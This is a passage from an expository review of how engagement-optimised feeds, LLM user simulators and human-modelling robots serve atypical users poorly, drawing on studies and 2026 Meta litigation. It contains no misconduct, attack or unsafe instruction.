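If the platform instead raises q, by offering posts that stay interesting for longer, session length and benefit increase together. If each increase in p also raises v by 0.8 times as much, the benefit rises from 5 to 6 as p goes from 0 to 0.5, then falls to zero at a p of about 0.9, while sessions keep getting longer. The platform sees only the sessions, so it can't tell when the benefit starts to fall.

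Kleinberg and colleagues mention in a footnote that this inner conflict differs between people. Extending their model shows why that matters for atypical users. Suppose p starts at 0 for everyone, and the platform then shows more posts about fitness and appearance. For 90% of users, the new mix is slightly more interesting, and q rises from 0.8 to 0.82. The other 10% find it hard to look away, and their p rises to 0.8.

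| Users | Posts per session, before and after | Benefit, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 5 → 5.6 | 5 → 5.6 |
| 10% | 5 → 9 | 5 → 1 |
| Average | 5 → 5.9 | 5 → 5.1 |

The average session is 18% longer, and the 10% account for 44% of the increase. They also lose four-fifths of their benefit, but the average benefit across all users still rises slightly. Even a platform that could measure benefit directly would approve the change if it looked only at the average. If it then personalised the feed to lengthen each user's sessions, it would get the largest increase by showing these posts to the people they serve worst.

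Two simplifications make the model optimistic about teenagers' experience. In the model, people can predict how much they will benefit from an app and will stay away if they expect to be worse off, but a teenager may keep returning to an app that makes her unhappy. The model also counts lost time as the only harm from an unwanted post, whereas Meta's researchers were concerned that posts might make teenagers feel worse about their bodies.

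Kleinberg and colleagues suggest that platforms supplement engagement data with other kinds of data, even in small amounts. A survey like Meta's could provide this, because it asks users directly for their considered views.

### Comparing engagement with what people say they want

*Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) tested whether Twitter's engagement-based feed gives people what they say they want. In February 2023, the researchers recruited 806 adults in the United States. A browser extension collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's ranking algorithm had chosen for each person, without showing them to that person. The researchers also collected the ten most recent tweets from accounts the person followed. Participants then saw both sets mixed in random order and said how each tweet made them feel and whether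 they wanted to see tweets like it.

Twitter's own experiments had shown that people spent more time on the platform when the algorithm ranked their tweets than when tweets appeared in chronological order. But participants rated the algorithm's choices only 0.06 standard deviations higher than the chronological feed, and they rated its political tweets 0.18 standard deviations lower. The algorithm's choices also expressed more anger (by 0.47 standard deviations) and made readers feel angrier (by 0.27) and slightly happier (by 0.12).

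These average differences in ratings are small, but the effect on some participants may have been much larger or in the opposite direction. The sample was younger and more Democratic than Twitter's users overall, and the study measured effects at one moment, not over months. It covered adults and mostly politics, so it is not direct evidence about teenagers and body image. It does show that a ranking on a real platform can increase the time people spend there while showing them political posts they would rather not see.

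Milli and colleagues also tried ranking tweets by people's answers. They scored each tweet 1 if the person wanted more like it, 0 if they were indifferent and −1 if they didn't, then picked the ten highest-scoring tweets from the 20 or so available. This feed was less angry and less partisan than Twitter's, mostly because it removed tweets from the other political side and attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on the other side were about as common as in Twitter's feed.

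What people say they want is also a proxy, and it can fail for the same users as engagement does. A teenager might sincerely ask for more posts about extreme diets and feel worse after seeing them. In its survey, Meta asked teenagers how they felt afterwards, which could reveal a problem that asking what they want to see would miss.

Milli and colleagues note that platforms seldom have such answers, so engagement remains the main basis for ranking. Most people will not rate 20 posts a day. Surveying willing users can reveal a problem, as it did at Meta, but the platform still has to rank posts for everyone who didn't answer.

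### Courts and the 2026 settlements

Meta's internal research became important evidence in lawsuits over teenagers' mental health. JURIST's *Meta agrees to court-enforced limits on teen social media use* (2026) reports that in June 2026 the federal judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers refused to decide the states' case in Meta's favour before trial, because the two sides disputed the facts about deception and harmful design. The Daily Journal reports that she also refused Meta's request to exclude internal studies that showed risks from its platforms, finding them relevant to the states' claims about misleading statements.

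The trial began on 18 August and ended in a settlement eight days later, so the court never decided whether Instagram's design had harmed teenagers. Meta did not admit wrongdoing but agreed to pay the states and territories up to about $18 billion, which includes money from a separate agreement with Texas. ComplexDiscovery reports that the judge entered the main agreement as a court judgment the same day.

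Lawsuits by individuals have also left the question mostly open. In March 2026 a Los Angeles jury found Meta and YouTube negligent and awarded a young woman $6 million, but a verdict about one person can't show how a feed affects a whole group. A later trial was due to examine the claims of an 18-year-old from Mississippi, who said the design of Instagram and Facebook had caused her disordered eating. Claims Journal's *Meta Settles With Teen During Trial Testing Claims Social Media Caused Depression* (2026) reports that Meta settled with her on 30 October, two days after jury selection began. Thousands of other lawsuits were still pending.

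The California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (2026) sets out the terms of the settlement with the states. They include a default limit of two hours a day on teenagers' use of the apps and a block from midnight to 6am, which only a parent can lift. Meta must hide like counts from teenagers, as Daisy did, and ban filters that imitate cosmetic procedures. It must also answer 90% of teenagers' reports of harmful content within six hours and offer them a feed that isn't personalised.

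The time limit reduces how many posts teenagers see but doesn't change the mix of posts. If a teenager who is dissatisfied with her body views 100 posts an hour and the shares from Meta's study still hold, she will see about 21 posts adjacent to eating disorders in her two hours, compared with about 7 for another teenager.

If personalisation caused the difference, the feed without it could change the mix of posts. A teenager has to choose that feed, but she can do so in a calm moment instead of deciding after every post whether to stop. In Kleinberg and colleagues' terms, this lets her reflective side make the decision. The feed would suit other atypical users less well, since a teenager with a rare hobby, like a listener with rare tastes, depends on personalisation to find anything of interest.

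Limits that apply to everyone can also harm people with unusual needs. The Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, welcomed the extra choices for families but objected that the settlement restricts all children's access "regardless of their individual needs" (Fortune, 2026). For example, a teenager isolated at home may have good reason to talk to friends online for more than two hours.

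An independent auditor will have access to Meta's data, systems and staff, and will publish summaries of its findings. Most of the obligations last ten years. The attorney general's summary doesn't list a requirement to repeat the survey and match the answers to what each teenager saw, so the auditor could find that Meta had met every listed term even if teenagers who felt bad about their bodies still saw three times as much of this content as others.

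Outside researchers may be able to check this, since Psychiatric Times (2026) reports that Meta intends to share data with an independent foundation for social media research. The researchers would need survey answers linked to individual viewing histories, because totals for all teenagers would not show the difference. Court documents described in Law360's *Meta Docs Reveal Plan To Discredit Teen-Harm Critic Haidt* give some reason not to leave the work to Meta alone. They indicate that the company had rebuffed its own staff's efforts to study how social media affects teenagers' health.

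## Simulated users as stand-ins for real ones

Matching survey answers to what people saw takes time and many willing participants. Chatbot developers often want results sooner, so they have a language model play the user. They give this user simulator a goal, such as exchanging a keyboard, and it trades messages with the chatbot until it reaches the goal or gives up. Developers can cheaply run thousands of these conversations for every new version, which they can't do with people.

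A simulator writes the user's messages and can also rate the chatbot's service, as in the experiment that trained chatbots on simulated ratings. It then stands in for both users' behavior and their opinions, and it can fail to represent atypical users in either role. If no simulated user types in fragments, the developer never sees how the chatbot treats people who do. If the ratings are too generous, poor service to those people looks acceptable.

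Three studies from 2026 compared simulated users with real people. Two used τ-bench, a public test of customer service agents, which are chatbots that can take actions such as changing an order. Each task gives the user a goal and the agent a company's database and rules. Afterwards, a program checks whether the agent left the database in the one correct state and gave the user the information the task required.

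### Shoppers who speak different dialects

Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Simulation*, replaced the simulator with people from the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria. The American participants described themselves as either White speakers of Standard American English or Black speakers of African American Vernacular English. To choose the tasks, they first ran the benchmark five times with GPT-4o as both agent and user. They then picked 18 retail tasks, three from each of six difficulty levels, set by how many of the five runs succeeded. Each participant tried four tasks with GPT-4o as the agent.

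| Participants | Agent's success rate | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| Standard American English, all ages | 50.6% | 11.7 |
| African American Vernacular English, all ages | 39.4% | 20.3 |
| Standard American English, 18–34 | 49.2% | 13.0 |
| African American Vernacular English, 18–34 | 41.0% | 18.9 |
| India, 18–34 | 46.2% | 18.9 |
| Kenya, 18–34 | 43.5% | 15.6 |
| Nigeria, 18–34 | 43.7% | 17.6 |

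Calibration error measures how far simulated results are from real ones, in percentage points:

calibration error = sum over difficulty levels of (level's share of conversations) × |success with people − success with simulator|

For example, the agent never succeeded with the simulator on the hardest tasks, but it succeeded with 30.8% of the American participants. At the level where it succeeded with the simulator 60% of the time, it succeeded with 39.0% of the participants. These gaps of 30.8 and 21.0 points average 25.9. If the formula kept the plus and minus signs, the gaps would largely cancel and average 4.9.

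This cancelling matters because the simulated success rate across all 18 tasks was exactly 50%, a result of how the researchers chose the tasks. Speakers of Standard American English had almost the same real success rate, so a developer who compared only the totals would think the simulator represented them nearly perfectly. The developer would also expect a 50% rate for speakers of African American Vernacular English and would not learn that their real rate was 39%.

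Some of the calibration error comes from how the researchers set the difficulty levels. A task with a true success rate of 30% has about a one in six chance of failing five times in a row, which would put it in the 0% level. But both groups' results were compared with the same simulated results, so this can't explain why the error was larger for one group.

The difference in success between the dialects remained after the researchers adjusted for age, education, experience with AI and task difficulty. It was largest among people aged 55 and over, where the success rates were 52.1% and 33.4%, though that group included only 22 speakers of African American Vernacular English. Because race and dialect always went together in the sample, the study can't show that dialect itself caused the difference.

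The differences between countries were not statistically significant. With about 40 people per country and four conversations each, the standard error of a difference is at least 5 or 6 points, about as large as the gap between Kenyans and young speakers of Standard American English. The agent may serve these countries equally well, or the study may have been too small to detect a moderate difference.

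Conversations with simulators also failed for different reasons than conversations with people. Seshadri and colleagues read 45 failed conversations of each kind. They attributed 49% of the failures with simulators to the agent and 40% to the user, compared with 24% and 62% of the failures with people. Simulators follow their instructions closely, so tests that rely on them will rarely show how an agent handles someone who is vague or has misunderstood.

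### Too cooperative and too positive

In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) had 451 crowd workers in the United States play the customer in all 165 of τ-bench's retail and airline tasks, with three people trying each task. They then replaced the people with 31 simulators and ran the same tasks with the same agent, GPT-5.2.

They combined six scores into a realism index that runs from 0 to 100. Four scores cover behaviour: communication style, how users give information, how they ask questions and express doubt, and how they react to problems. The fifth compares the agent's success rates with simulators and with people, and the sixth compares the ratings they gave. Each behaviour score averages several measures of the form

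similarity = 100 × 2 × (smaller rate) / (simulator's rate + people's rate).

GPT-4o used polite words in 49.0% of its messages, compared with 15.3% of people's, for a similarity score of 48. Only 1.0% of its messages had three words or fewer, compared with 29.0% of people's, for a similarity score of 7.

The best simulator, DeepSeek-V3.1, scored 76.0 on the index. Humans scored 92.7 when the researchers compared groups of participants with one another. More advanced models were not reliably more realistic. Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 74.7, for example, while the much newer Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 61.7.

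In one task, the customer had to return an air purifier. When the agent asked for identification, the human customer typed only a name and a postcode, and took eight turns to finish. GPT-4o, simulating the customer, wrote full, friendly sentences and finished in three. In another task, the agent found the wrong booking. The human repeated "Wrong reservation", while GPT-4o apologised and let the agent continue with that booking.

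Such cooperative customers make an agent's work easier. The agent succeeded 63.6% of the time with people and more often with most of the general-purpose simulators, up to 77.8%.

The simulators also rated the agent too positively. Zhou and colleagues looked closely at GPT-5.1, whose ratings were about as accurate as the average simulator's. Its ratings were 1.11 points higher than people's on a three-point scale for how human the agent seemed, and 0.83 points higher on a five-point scale for willingness to use the agent again. A developer who relied on these ratings would miss much of the irritation that people reported.

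The program that checks the database is also an imperfect measure of success. People considered the agent successful in 71% of the conversations that the program marked as failures, and unsuccessful or only partly successful in 33% of those it passed. The comparison of dialects used the same kind of check, so its success rates may not show how well the agent served people by their own standards.

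The people in both studies were also stand-ins, since researchers paid them to pretend to be customers. Someone who has lost their own money may be angrier, more careful or more persistent than someone playing a part. Some of the failures blamed on users may have happened because participants rushed through the instructions.

Zhou and colleagues also kept only the conversations that a language model rated as good role-play. In a check against one researcher's judgement, the model wrongly rejected 6 of 40 acceptable conversations. If it tended to reject conversations with people who write in unusual ways, the human data in the comparison also lost some atypical users.

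Most of the index compares averages. A simulator that is polite in 15% of its messages would match the human average even if 15% of people were always polite and the rest never were. Researchers have to compare the whole distribution of behaviour across people to find out whether a simulator reproduces unusual ones.

### Comparing distributions of behaviour

Mehri, Laban and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors*, made this comparison for 24 simulators. They took 5,000 coding conversations and 5,000 writing conversations from WildChat, a public dataset of real people's chats with ChatGPT models. For each conversation, they gave the simulator a summary of the real user's goal and had it talk to a chatbot. The method then has four steps:

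1. **Describe.** A language model describes how the user behaved in each real and simulated conversation. The description covers how the user makes requests, reacts to answers, gives background and writes, and what each message does, such as asking or agreeing. It leaves out the topic.
2. **Embed.** Another model turns each description into a list of numbers, so that similar descriptions get similar lists.
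3. **Cluster.** An algorithm sorts all the lists into 500 clusters, each representing a way of behaving. One cluster might contain users who issue bare commands and never comment on the answers.
4. **Compare.** The researchers calculate what share of real users and what share of simulated users falls into each cluster, and measure how far the two sets of shares differ.

The descriptions are essential because when the researchers embedded the raw conversations instead, shared topics and vocabulary made every simulator look close to real users. To test the clusters, the researchers showed 15 people sets of three descriptions, two from the same cluster. The participants identified the odd one out 87% of the time, compared with 33% for guessing.

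A simulator can go wrong by omitting behaviour that real users show or by inventing behaviour that they rarely show. If P is a cluster's share of real users and Q is its share of simulated users, two measures separate these errors:

forward KL divergence = sum over clusters of P × ln(P/Q)

backward KL divergence = sum over clusters of Q × ln(Q/P)

The forward measure is large when many real users fall into clusters with few simulated ones. The backward measure is large in the opposite case. The following example has three clusters and two invented simulators.

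| | Real users | Simulator that omits | Simulator that invents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full, polite requests | 80% | 97% | 65% |
| Terse commands | 18% | 1% | 15% |
| Effusive thanks | 2% | 2% | 20% |
| Forward KL divergence | – | 0.37 | 0.15 |
| Backward KL divergence | – | 0.16 | 0.30 |

A third measure, Jensen–Shannon divergence, reflects both errors. It compares each distribution with the average of the two and ranges from 0 for identical distributions to about 0.69 for no overlap.

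On coding, Gemini 3.1 Pro came closest to real users, with a Jensen–Shannon divergence of 0.246. Two sets of real users with similar goals differed by only 0.028. Every simulator did worse on writing, where the smallest divergence from real users was 0.411, compared with 0.020 between sets of real users.

Mehri and colleagues found that, when simulating users in coding conversations, Gemini 3.1 Pro omitted many of the terse, businesslike users who give orders and invented greetings, thanks and enthusiasm. It did reproduce users who reject a solution or ask for an alternative.

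The simulators may not have caused the whole gap. The real users talked to older ChatGPT models while the simulators talked to a Qwen model, and people adjust their behaviour to the chatbot they use. A short summary of a goal also leaves out much of what the real user knew. The conversations were all in English and came from a public site that probably attracted many software developers, so even the real users were a narrow group.

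### How atypical users disappear

Terse users are common enough for their absence to affect the overall figure, but rarer users may not be. Suppose a simulator never behaves like 2% of real users but reproduces everyone else in the right proportions. The Jensen–Shannon divergence is then only 0.007, a quarter of the 0.028 between two sets of real users. The missing group would have to make up about 8% of users for the divergence to reach 0.028. The forward measure would be infinite because Q is zero for the missing cluster, but the researchers smooth the shares to keep it finite.

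The individual clusters are more informative. If one contains 100 real conversations and no simulated ones, the developer can read those conversations and see who is missing from the tests. The developer could repeat this after release with new conversations, then check how well the chatbot served the people in the neglected clusters. Unlike an A/B test, this doesn't depend on those people giving ratings.

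Clustering can still miss very small groups. With 10,000 conversations in 500 clusters, the average cluster holds 20. A group that makes up 1 in 1,000 real users would supply about five of the 5,000 real conversations, and the algorithm would probably put those five in a cluster with conversations from more common kinds of users.

Triaridis, Sharp and Jojic (2026), in *Mine, Sample, Render*, used the same procedure on coding conversations but also measured the share of clusters of real behaviour that contained at least one simulated user. It was 63% when GPT-5.5 simulated the users and 30% when GPT-4o did. A developer using GPT-4o would therefore have had no test for most of the ways real users behaved.

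A chatbot trained on such conversations would have no examples of the missing users to learn from, and one tested on the same conversations could fail those users without getting a lower score. Both effects are plausible, but Mehri and colleagues did not measure them.

*On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents* (Zhou, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) provides more direct evidence that overall scores can miss a faulty minority. The researchers introduced ten faults into simulated users, such as abandoning the original goal or approving broken work, and tested whether existing measures detected them. The behavioural part of the realism index detected none, and three other sets of measures each detected five or six. The researchers' own set detected all ten, though they had designed it in response to the gaps in the others.

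Even the researchers' measures of overall behaviour worked poorly when only some of the simulated users were faulty. The measures easily detected a population in which everyone approved broken work, but not one in which half did. The researchers therefore also compare each simulated user with the person it is meant to represent, checking whether it keeps that person's goal, requirements and manner.

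### Attempts to make simulators more realistic

The simplest remedy is to use more than one simulator. When Mehri and colleagues chose at random between Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 for each coding conversation, the divergence fell from 0.246 to 0.226. A mixture can correct for the habits of each model, but it can't include behaviour that neither produces. Many of the simulators also behaved similarly, so agreement between several of them isn't strong evidence about people.

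Instructing simulators to act more like real users has had mixed results. Zhou and colleagues told GPT-5-mini to reveal information gradually, vary its tone and show frustration. It became less polite, as intended, but the share of its messages expressing uncertainty rose from 7% to 13%, compared with 6% for people. Its realism score fell from 70.9 to 64.6. Seshadri and colleagues gave the simulator a name and city from each country. Calibration error fell by 7.9 points for Indian participants but rose by 8.6 for Kenyans. Asking the simulator to be less polite reduced the error by 4.9 points for speakers of African American Vernacular English but raised it by 2.4 for speakers of Standard American English.

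Telling a model to play an unusual person often doesn't produce a convincing imitation. *"Act Like a 5th Grader" is Not Enough* (2026) notes that simulators often know too much to play young learners convincingly. In *AutoSim* (2026), simulated users of a search system wrote 37.5 words per message, compared with 12.8 for real users. No change to the prompt made their messages hard to tell from real ones, but further training of the model closed the gap.

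Prompts can fix narrower problems. *Do Simulated Users Push Back Like Real Users?* (2026) examined how users respond when a chatbot challenges their opinion. Being challenged had a far smaller effect on how often one GPT simulator pushed back than on how often real people did, but a prompt that limited the simulator's knowledge restored the effect.

Part of the difficulty is that most simulators are chatbots trained to be helpful. *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation* (2026) links this training to flattery, less varied language and a tendency to drift out of character. It favours base models, which have not had this training. A preliminary test by Mehri and colleagues supports this, since a small base model came closer to real users on writing than the chatbot version of the same model. RLHF can remove minority opinions from a chatbot's answers, so it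 may also make the chatbot worse at playing people who hold them.

Developers can also train simulators on real human behaviour. UserLM-8b, a small model trained on users' messages, had the lowest divergence on writing, but its training data came from WildChat and overlapped with the test, so the result may be too favourable. It scored 62.0 on the realism index and sometimes introduced itself as the customer service agent. HumanLM-opinion, another such model, nearly matched Gemini 3.1 Pro on coding but scored 46.9 on the index, the lowest of the 31. Zhou and colleagues suspect that these models have trouble following complicated task instructions. Like pooled reward models, simulators trained this way will mostly fit the people who are common in the data.

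Triaridis and colleagues instead keep the simulator as it is and tell it which traits to show. A language model compares 600 real conversations and lists the ways in which users differ. The system records how often these traits occur together, draws a combination for each simulated user and includes it in the prompt. This raised the share of real clusters with at least one simulated user from 30% to 73% for GPT-4o, and from 63% to 78% for GPT-5.5. Adding ready-made personas lowered both figures. But the system can only draw traits that appear in those 600 conversations, and a trait found in 1 in 1,000 users has a 45% chance of appearing there.

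In a later paper, *Learning User Representations to Improve Simulation Fidelity*, Mehri, Laban and colleagues (2026) trained a small model to describe how a particular person behaves, so that a simulator could imitate that person. The divergence was 0.273 with these descriptions and 0.389 when the simulator received only a description of the task from the untrained model. The simulator imitated people less well on a new task, where descriptions of the right person were only modestly better than descriptions of someone else. The descriptions also create a privacy risk. When another model used them to identify which of four conversations came from the same person, it was right 51% of the time, about twice the rate expected from guessing.

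Even a perfectly realistic simulator would seldom simulate atypical users. As with the tests for people at risk, a developer would have to include them far more often than they occur, which requires knowing how they behave. Zhou and colleagues recommend using simulators for broad comparisons, then having people repeat a smaller set of tasks to check whether the conclusions hold. The developer would need to deliberately recruit atypical users for that check, because a random sample would include few of them.

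## Robots that check whether their model of a person still fits

Comparing simulated users with real ones can show a developer which kinds of people a test leaves out, but it takes thousands of conversations and reveals little about any one person. A robot that moves around people has to find out within seconds whether its model fits the person in front of it. Fisac, Bajcsy and colleagues (2018) proposed a way to do this in *Probabilistically Safe Robot Planning with Confidence-Based Human Predictions*. Their example is a quadcopter, a small four-rotor drone, that has to cross a room where someone is walking. It predicts where the person will go and plans a route to avoid them. If the person does something the model leaves out, such as stepping around spilled coffee that the quadcopter can't detect, the prediction will be wrong and the two may collide.

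### Model confidence

The quadcopter's model is "noisily rational". It assumes that people mostly take the steps that serve their goal best but sometimes take worse ones. Each possible step has a value, Q. For someone walking to a door, Q is minus the length of the shortest route that starts with that step, so detours have lower values. The model gives each step the probability

P(step) = exp(β × Q(step)) / sum over all possible steps of exp(β × Q)

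With only two possible steps, this is the Bradley–Terry formula, and β has the same role as in the work on distortion. If one step is worth 2 more than the other, the person takes it with probability 0.88 when β is 1 and 0.5 when β is 0.

Researchers usually call β the rationality coefficient, and a value near 0 describes someone who acts at random. Fisac and colleagues reinterpret it as model confidence, an estimate of how well the robot's model explains what the person is doing now. Someone who walks around spilled coffee is acting sensibly, but a model that doesn't include the spill will explain their path poorly. This interpretation also suits atypical users, because it attributes a poor fit to the model rather than the person.

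The quadcopter keeps a belief, in the form of probabilities, over about ten possible values of β. After every step it observes, it updates them by Bayes' rule:

new belief in a value of β = old belief × P(observed step, given that β) / sum of the same product over all values of β

Suppose a person takes the expected step with probability 0.88 if the robot's model of them fits, and 0.5 if it doesn't. The robot starts with a 90% probability that the model fits, and the person takes three unexpected steps in a row. Each one multiplies the odds that the model fits by 0.12/0.5, or 0.24.

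| Unexpected steps so far | Belief that the model fits | Predicted chance that the next step is the expected one |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 84% |
| 1 | 68% | 76% |
| 2 | 34% | 63% |
| 3 | 11% | 54% |

The robot's predictions now cover a wider area, which changes its route. Fisac and colleagues let the quadcopter follow a path only if the estimated chance of a collision is at most 1%. Some paths would meet the person only if they took four unexpected steps in a row. At the start, the chance of this is 0.6%, so the robot may take such a path. After the three unexpected steps, the chance is 5.6%, so the robot has to choose a path farther from the person.

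The robot's confidence in its model recovers more slowly than it falls. Each expected step multiplies the odds that the model fits by only 1.76, so confidence takes eight such steps to climb from 11% back to 90%. Between observations, Fisac and colleagues also let the belief drift towards equal probabilities, so older steps count for less and a long run of correct predictions doesn't delay the response to a change in behaviour.

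To test the method, the researchers recorded 16 people walking in three settings and replayed the recordings to a simulated quadcopter. They compared the method with two versions that kept β fixed, one high and one low. When people walked straight to a goal that the model contained, all three versions did about equally well. When people had to avoid the coffee, the version that estimated β almost always kept a safe distance, while both fixed versions came closer to them and took longer to reach the destination. When people ended by walking to a goal missing from the model, estimating β saved several seconds without bringing the quadcopter closer to them. Because the walkers were recordings, the test can't show how people would have reacted to the robot.

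### How quickly a robot can notice

If the robot is already close to the person, three unexpected steps may be too many. In *Analyzing Human Models that Adapt Online*, Bajcsy, Siththaranjan and colleagues (2021) calculated the shortest time in which a robot could learn that its model was wrong. They searched a person's possible movements for those that would change the robot's belief fastest.

In a simulated bookshop, the robot's model predicted that the person would head for the door. The minimum time for the robot's estimated probability that the model didn't fit to rise from 50% to 90% ranged from 0.9 to 2.72 seconds, depending on where the person started. At the simulation's walking speed, a person covers 0.5 to 1.6 metres in that time. Detection would take longer if the person's movements were less revealing. It was slowest in cramped corners, where every open route was consistent both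 with heading for the door and with going somewhere else.

The robot also took longer to detect a poor fit when it started with more trust in its model. In the worked example, a robot that began 99% confident that its model fit would still be 58% confident after three unexpected steps. A developer whose model suits nearly everybody has good reason to set the starting confidence that high. Unusual people therefore have to supply more evidence, as the specialists did with a personalised reward model.

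### What caution costs

A robot could avoid the problem by always preparing for the worst case. *Safety Assurances for Human-Robot Interaction via Confidence-aware Game-theoretic Human Models* (Tian, Sun and colleagues, 2021) measures the drawbacks of this approach for a self-driving car with a safety monitor that takes over the controls when a collision could become unavoidable. A worst-case monitor guards against anything the other driver could physically do, so it often interrupts harmless manoeuvres.

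The alternative monitor uses a model in which each driver either leads or gives way, taking the other's response into account. While the other driver's behaviour fits this model, the monitor ignores very unlikely movements. As its confidence in the model falls, it goes back to guarding against every possible movement. The table shows the percentage of time steps in which each monitor took over in a simulated roundabout.

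| Simulated driver | Worst-case monitor | Monitor with model confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Behaves as modelled | 23.3 | 4.7 |
| Behaves as modelled, with errors | 29.8 | 7.3 |
| Distracted, ignores the other car | 42.1 | 41.7 |

Neither monitor allowed a collision. Tian and colleagues then removed the estimate of model confidence, so that the monitor relied on the model completely. With the distracted driver, it took over in only 11.3% of time steps, and the cars collided in five of the 20 trials (25%). The sample is too small to establish the exact rate, but the cause is clear. The monitor protected against a range of movements that didn't include the driver's real ones.

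The table also shows that the car remains cautious mainly around drivers who don't fit its model. Around drivers who do fit, it interrupts itself about a fifth as often as it would with the worst-case monitor, but around the distracted driver it does so almost as often. If a person's behaviour is always unusual, the robot's confidence in its model of them stays low. A robot that keeps its distance from a wheelchair user whose movements it can't predict is safe, but it may be useless to them.

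### When nothing the robot can represent fits

Like a reward model, a robot that helps someone has to infer what the person wants. *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2020) extended model confidence to this problem. In the paper, a person teaches a robot arm to carry a cup of coffee by guiding it through the movement. The robot's model can represent three preferences and mixtures of them: moving efficiently, keeping the cup near the table, and keeping it away from a laptop.

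Ordinary Bayesian learning estimates which of these wishes is most likely. Bobu and colleagues also estimate β separately for each one. If β is high for any of them, the robot's model probably covers what the person wants. If β is low for all of them, the person probably wants something outside the model, and the robot can stop and ask, or ignore the input and continue as before.

Twelve people gave demonstrations. When they kept the cup away from the laptop, 10 of the 12 demonstrations produced high confidence (β) in the right wish. When they kept the cup away from their own bodies, a wish the model couldn't represent, β was low for every wish it could.

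In a further study, 12 participants pushed the arm to correct it while it moved. Here the method estimates β from how much harder a person pushed than was needed to change the movement's known features by the same amount. If they pushed much harder than needed, they were probably trying to change something else. Without this estimate, an arm that learned from every push could mistake an attempt to straighten a tilted cup for a preference about the cup's height above the table. Estimating β significantly reduced such errors when the correction concerned something outside the model, and made no significant difference when it didn't. However, the cup stays tilted if the arm only ignores the push. Participants' answers about unwanted changes differed with and without the estimate, but their answers about whether the robot had done the task as they wanted did not.

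The robot's next step is to learn the wish its model is missing. Zurek, Bobu and colleagues (2021) did this in *Situational Confidence Assistance for Lifelong Shared Autonomy* with a simulated robot arm that people steered from a keyboard. The arm guesses the user's goal and blends its own movement towards that goal with the user's commands. The user's share of control is 1/β, capped at 1, where β is the confidence in the most likely goal. The user has a quarter of the control when β is 4 and full control when β is 1 or less.

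They also explain why comparing the known goals with one another isn't enough. Suppose a person's movement has a probability of 1 in 1,000 under the first goal and 1 in 100,000 under the second. If the model contains only these two goals and treats them as equally likely beforehand, Bayes' rule gives the first a probability of 99%, even though the movement is very unlikely under both. In one of their tests, a method based on this comparison would have taken all control away from the user and steered towards the wrong goal. The grouping step in MaxMin-RLHF has the same flaw.

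Eleven people tried the arm. When they reached for a goal that the model lacked, or tried to pour from a cup, the version that used model confidence left them in control. It did about as well as no assistance, and significantly better than an earlier method that kept pulling towards a known goal. Participants then gave five demonstrations of each new task. Once these were added to the model, both tasks took less effort with the arm's help than without it, and the improvement was greater for pouring, the harder task.

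Low confidence shows that a model has failed but not why, much as a low r² in distributional preference learning doesn't explain a disagreement. Zurek and colleagues warn that a robot could mistake a very erratic user with a familiar goal for someone with a new one. The robot should give more assistance to a person with a hand tremor, but less to someone with a new goal. If it confuses the two, the person with the tremor might get no help with a task the robot already knows how to do, and be asked for demonstrations that are just as shaky.

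### Checks on reward models and recommenders

These robotics papers introduced the idea, and several papers from 2025 and 2026 apply related checks to software that serves individual users. The simplest check compares a system's predictions with what each person then does. In the earlier music example, the model's predictions for Dev, the folk fan, were far from what he played. The streaming service could tell from these errors that the model didn't fit him, without knowing that folk fans exist.

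People's preferences between chatbot responses are noisier, so the check needs more evidence. Suppose a reward model predicts 75% of a typical user's choices but only 50% of an atypical user's, and the developer flags anyone for whom it correctly predicts at most 10 of 20 new choices. This rule catches 59% of atypical users and wrongly flags 1.4% of typical users. If 5% of users are atypical, about two-thirds of the flags are correct. If only 1% are, about 30% are correct. A flag then justifies asking the user a few more questions, but not switching to a different model.

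In *Test-Time Personalization*, Zhang and He (2026) checked how well a reward model worked for individual users. Their system writes up to 30 candidate texts and shows the one the model scores highest. For each user, they calculated the correlation between the model's scores and the quality of the texts, measured by how closely the wording matched what the user had written. According to their analysis, the benefit of choosing by score is roughly this correlation times the benefit of choosing perfectly, so at a correlation of 0.1 the user gets about a tenth of the possible improvement.

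On product reviews, separate reward models for each user had an average correlation of 0.43, compared with 0.40 for one pooled model. But for 25% of users, the personal model's correlation was below 0.1 because it gave nearly the same score to everything. The pooled model's correlation was at least 0.1 for every user. The test covered only the 20 people with the longest histories, so 25% is about five people. Models for people with less data would probably fail at least as often.

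In their remedy, the reward model estimates a variance as well as a score, and training gives less weight to examples with a high variance. This closed 51% to 84% of the gap to perfect selection across five writing tasks. The finished system chooses by score alone, so the variance improves training but isn't used to flag particular users. The check also depends on texts that users wrote for themselves, which most chatbot developers lack.

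A recommender can estimate its own reliability before it receives feedback. In *Are Recommenders Self-Aware?*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2025) randomly switch off parts of a recommender's description of the user and calculate how likely it is to produce the same ranking again. For a list of three songs, this means multiplying the probabilities that each of the three pairs keeps its order. The whole ranking has a probability of 0.73 if each pair's probability is 0.9, and 0.22 if each is 0.6. Across six real datasets, less certain rankings tended to be worse, for both active and inactive users.

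In a simpler test on artificial data, though, the correlation between uncertainty and accuracy was only −0.23 to −0.30, so uncertainty explained less than a tenth of the variation. The correlation was also weaker when the recommender had less data, which is a drawback for people with rare tastes because there is little data about them.

Reward models seldom come with an estimate of their own uncertainty. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2026) points out that an ordinary reward model doesn't show when its scores are unreliable, so training may push a chatbot towards an answer that scored well by accident. *RewardUQ* (2026) offers a framework for comparing ways to add an uncertainty estimate. *Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) instead detects unstable judgements from patterns inside the reward model, without retraining it.

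*Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) describes Sentinel, a monitor that watches the robot's own behaviour. It checks the planned movements for erratic changes and uses a model that can interpret video to judge whether the task is progressing. Such monitors are for out-of-distribution situations, which are unlike the training data.

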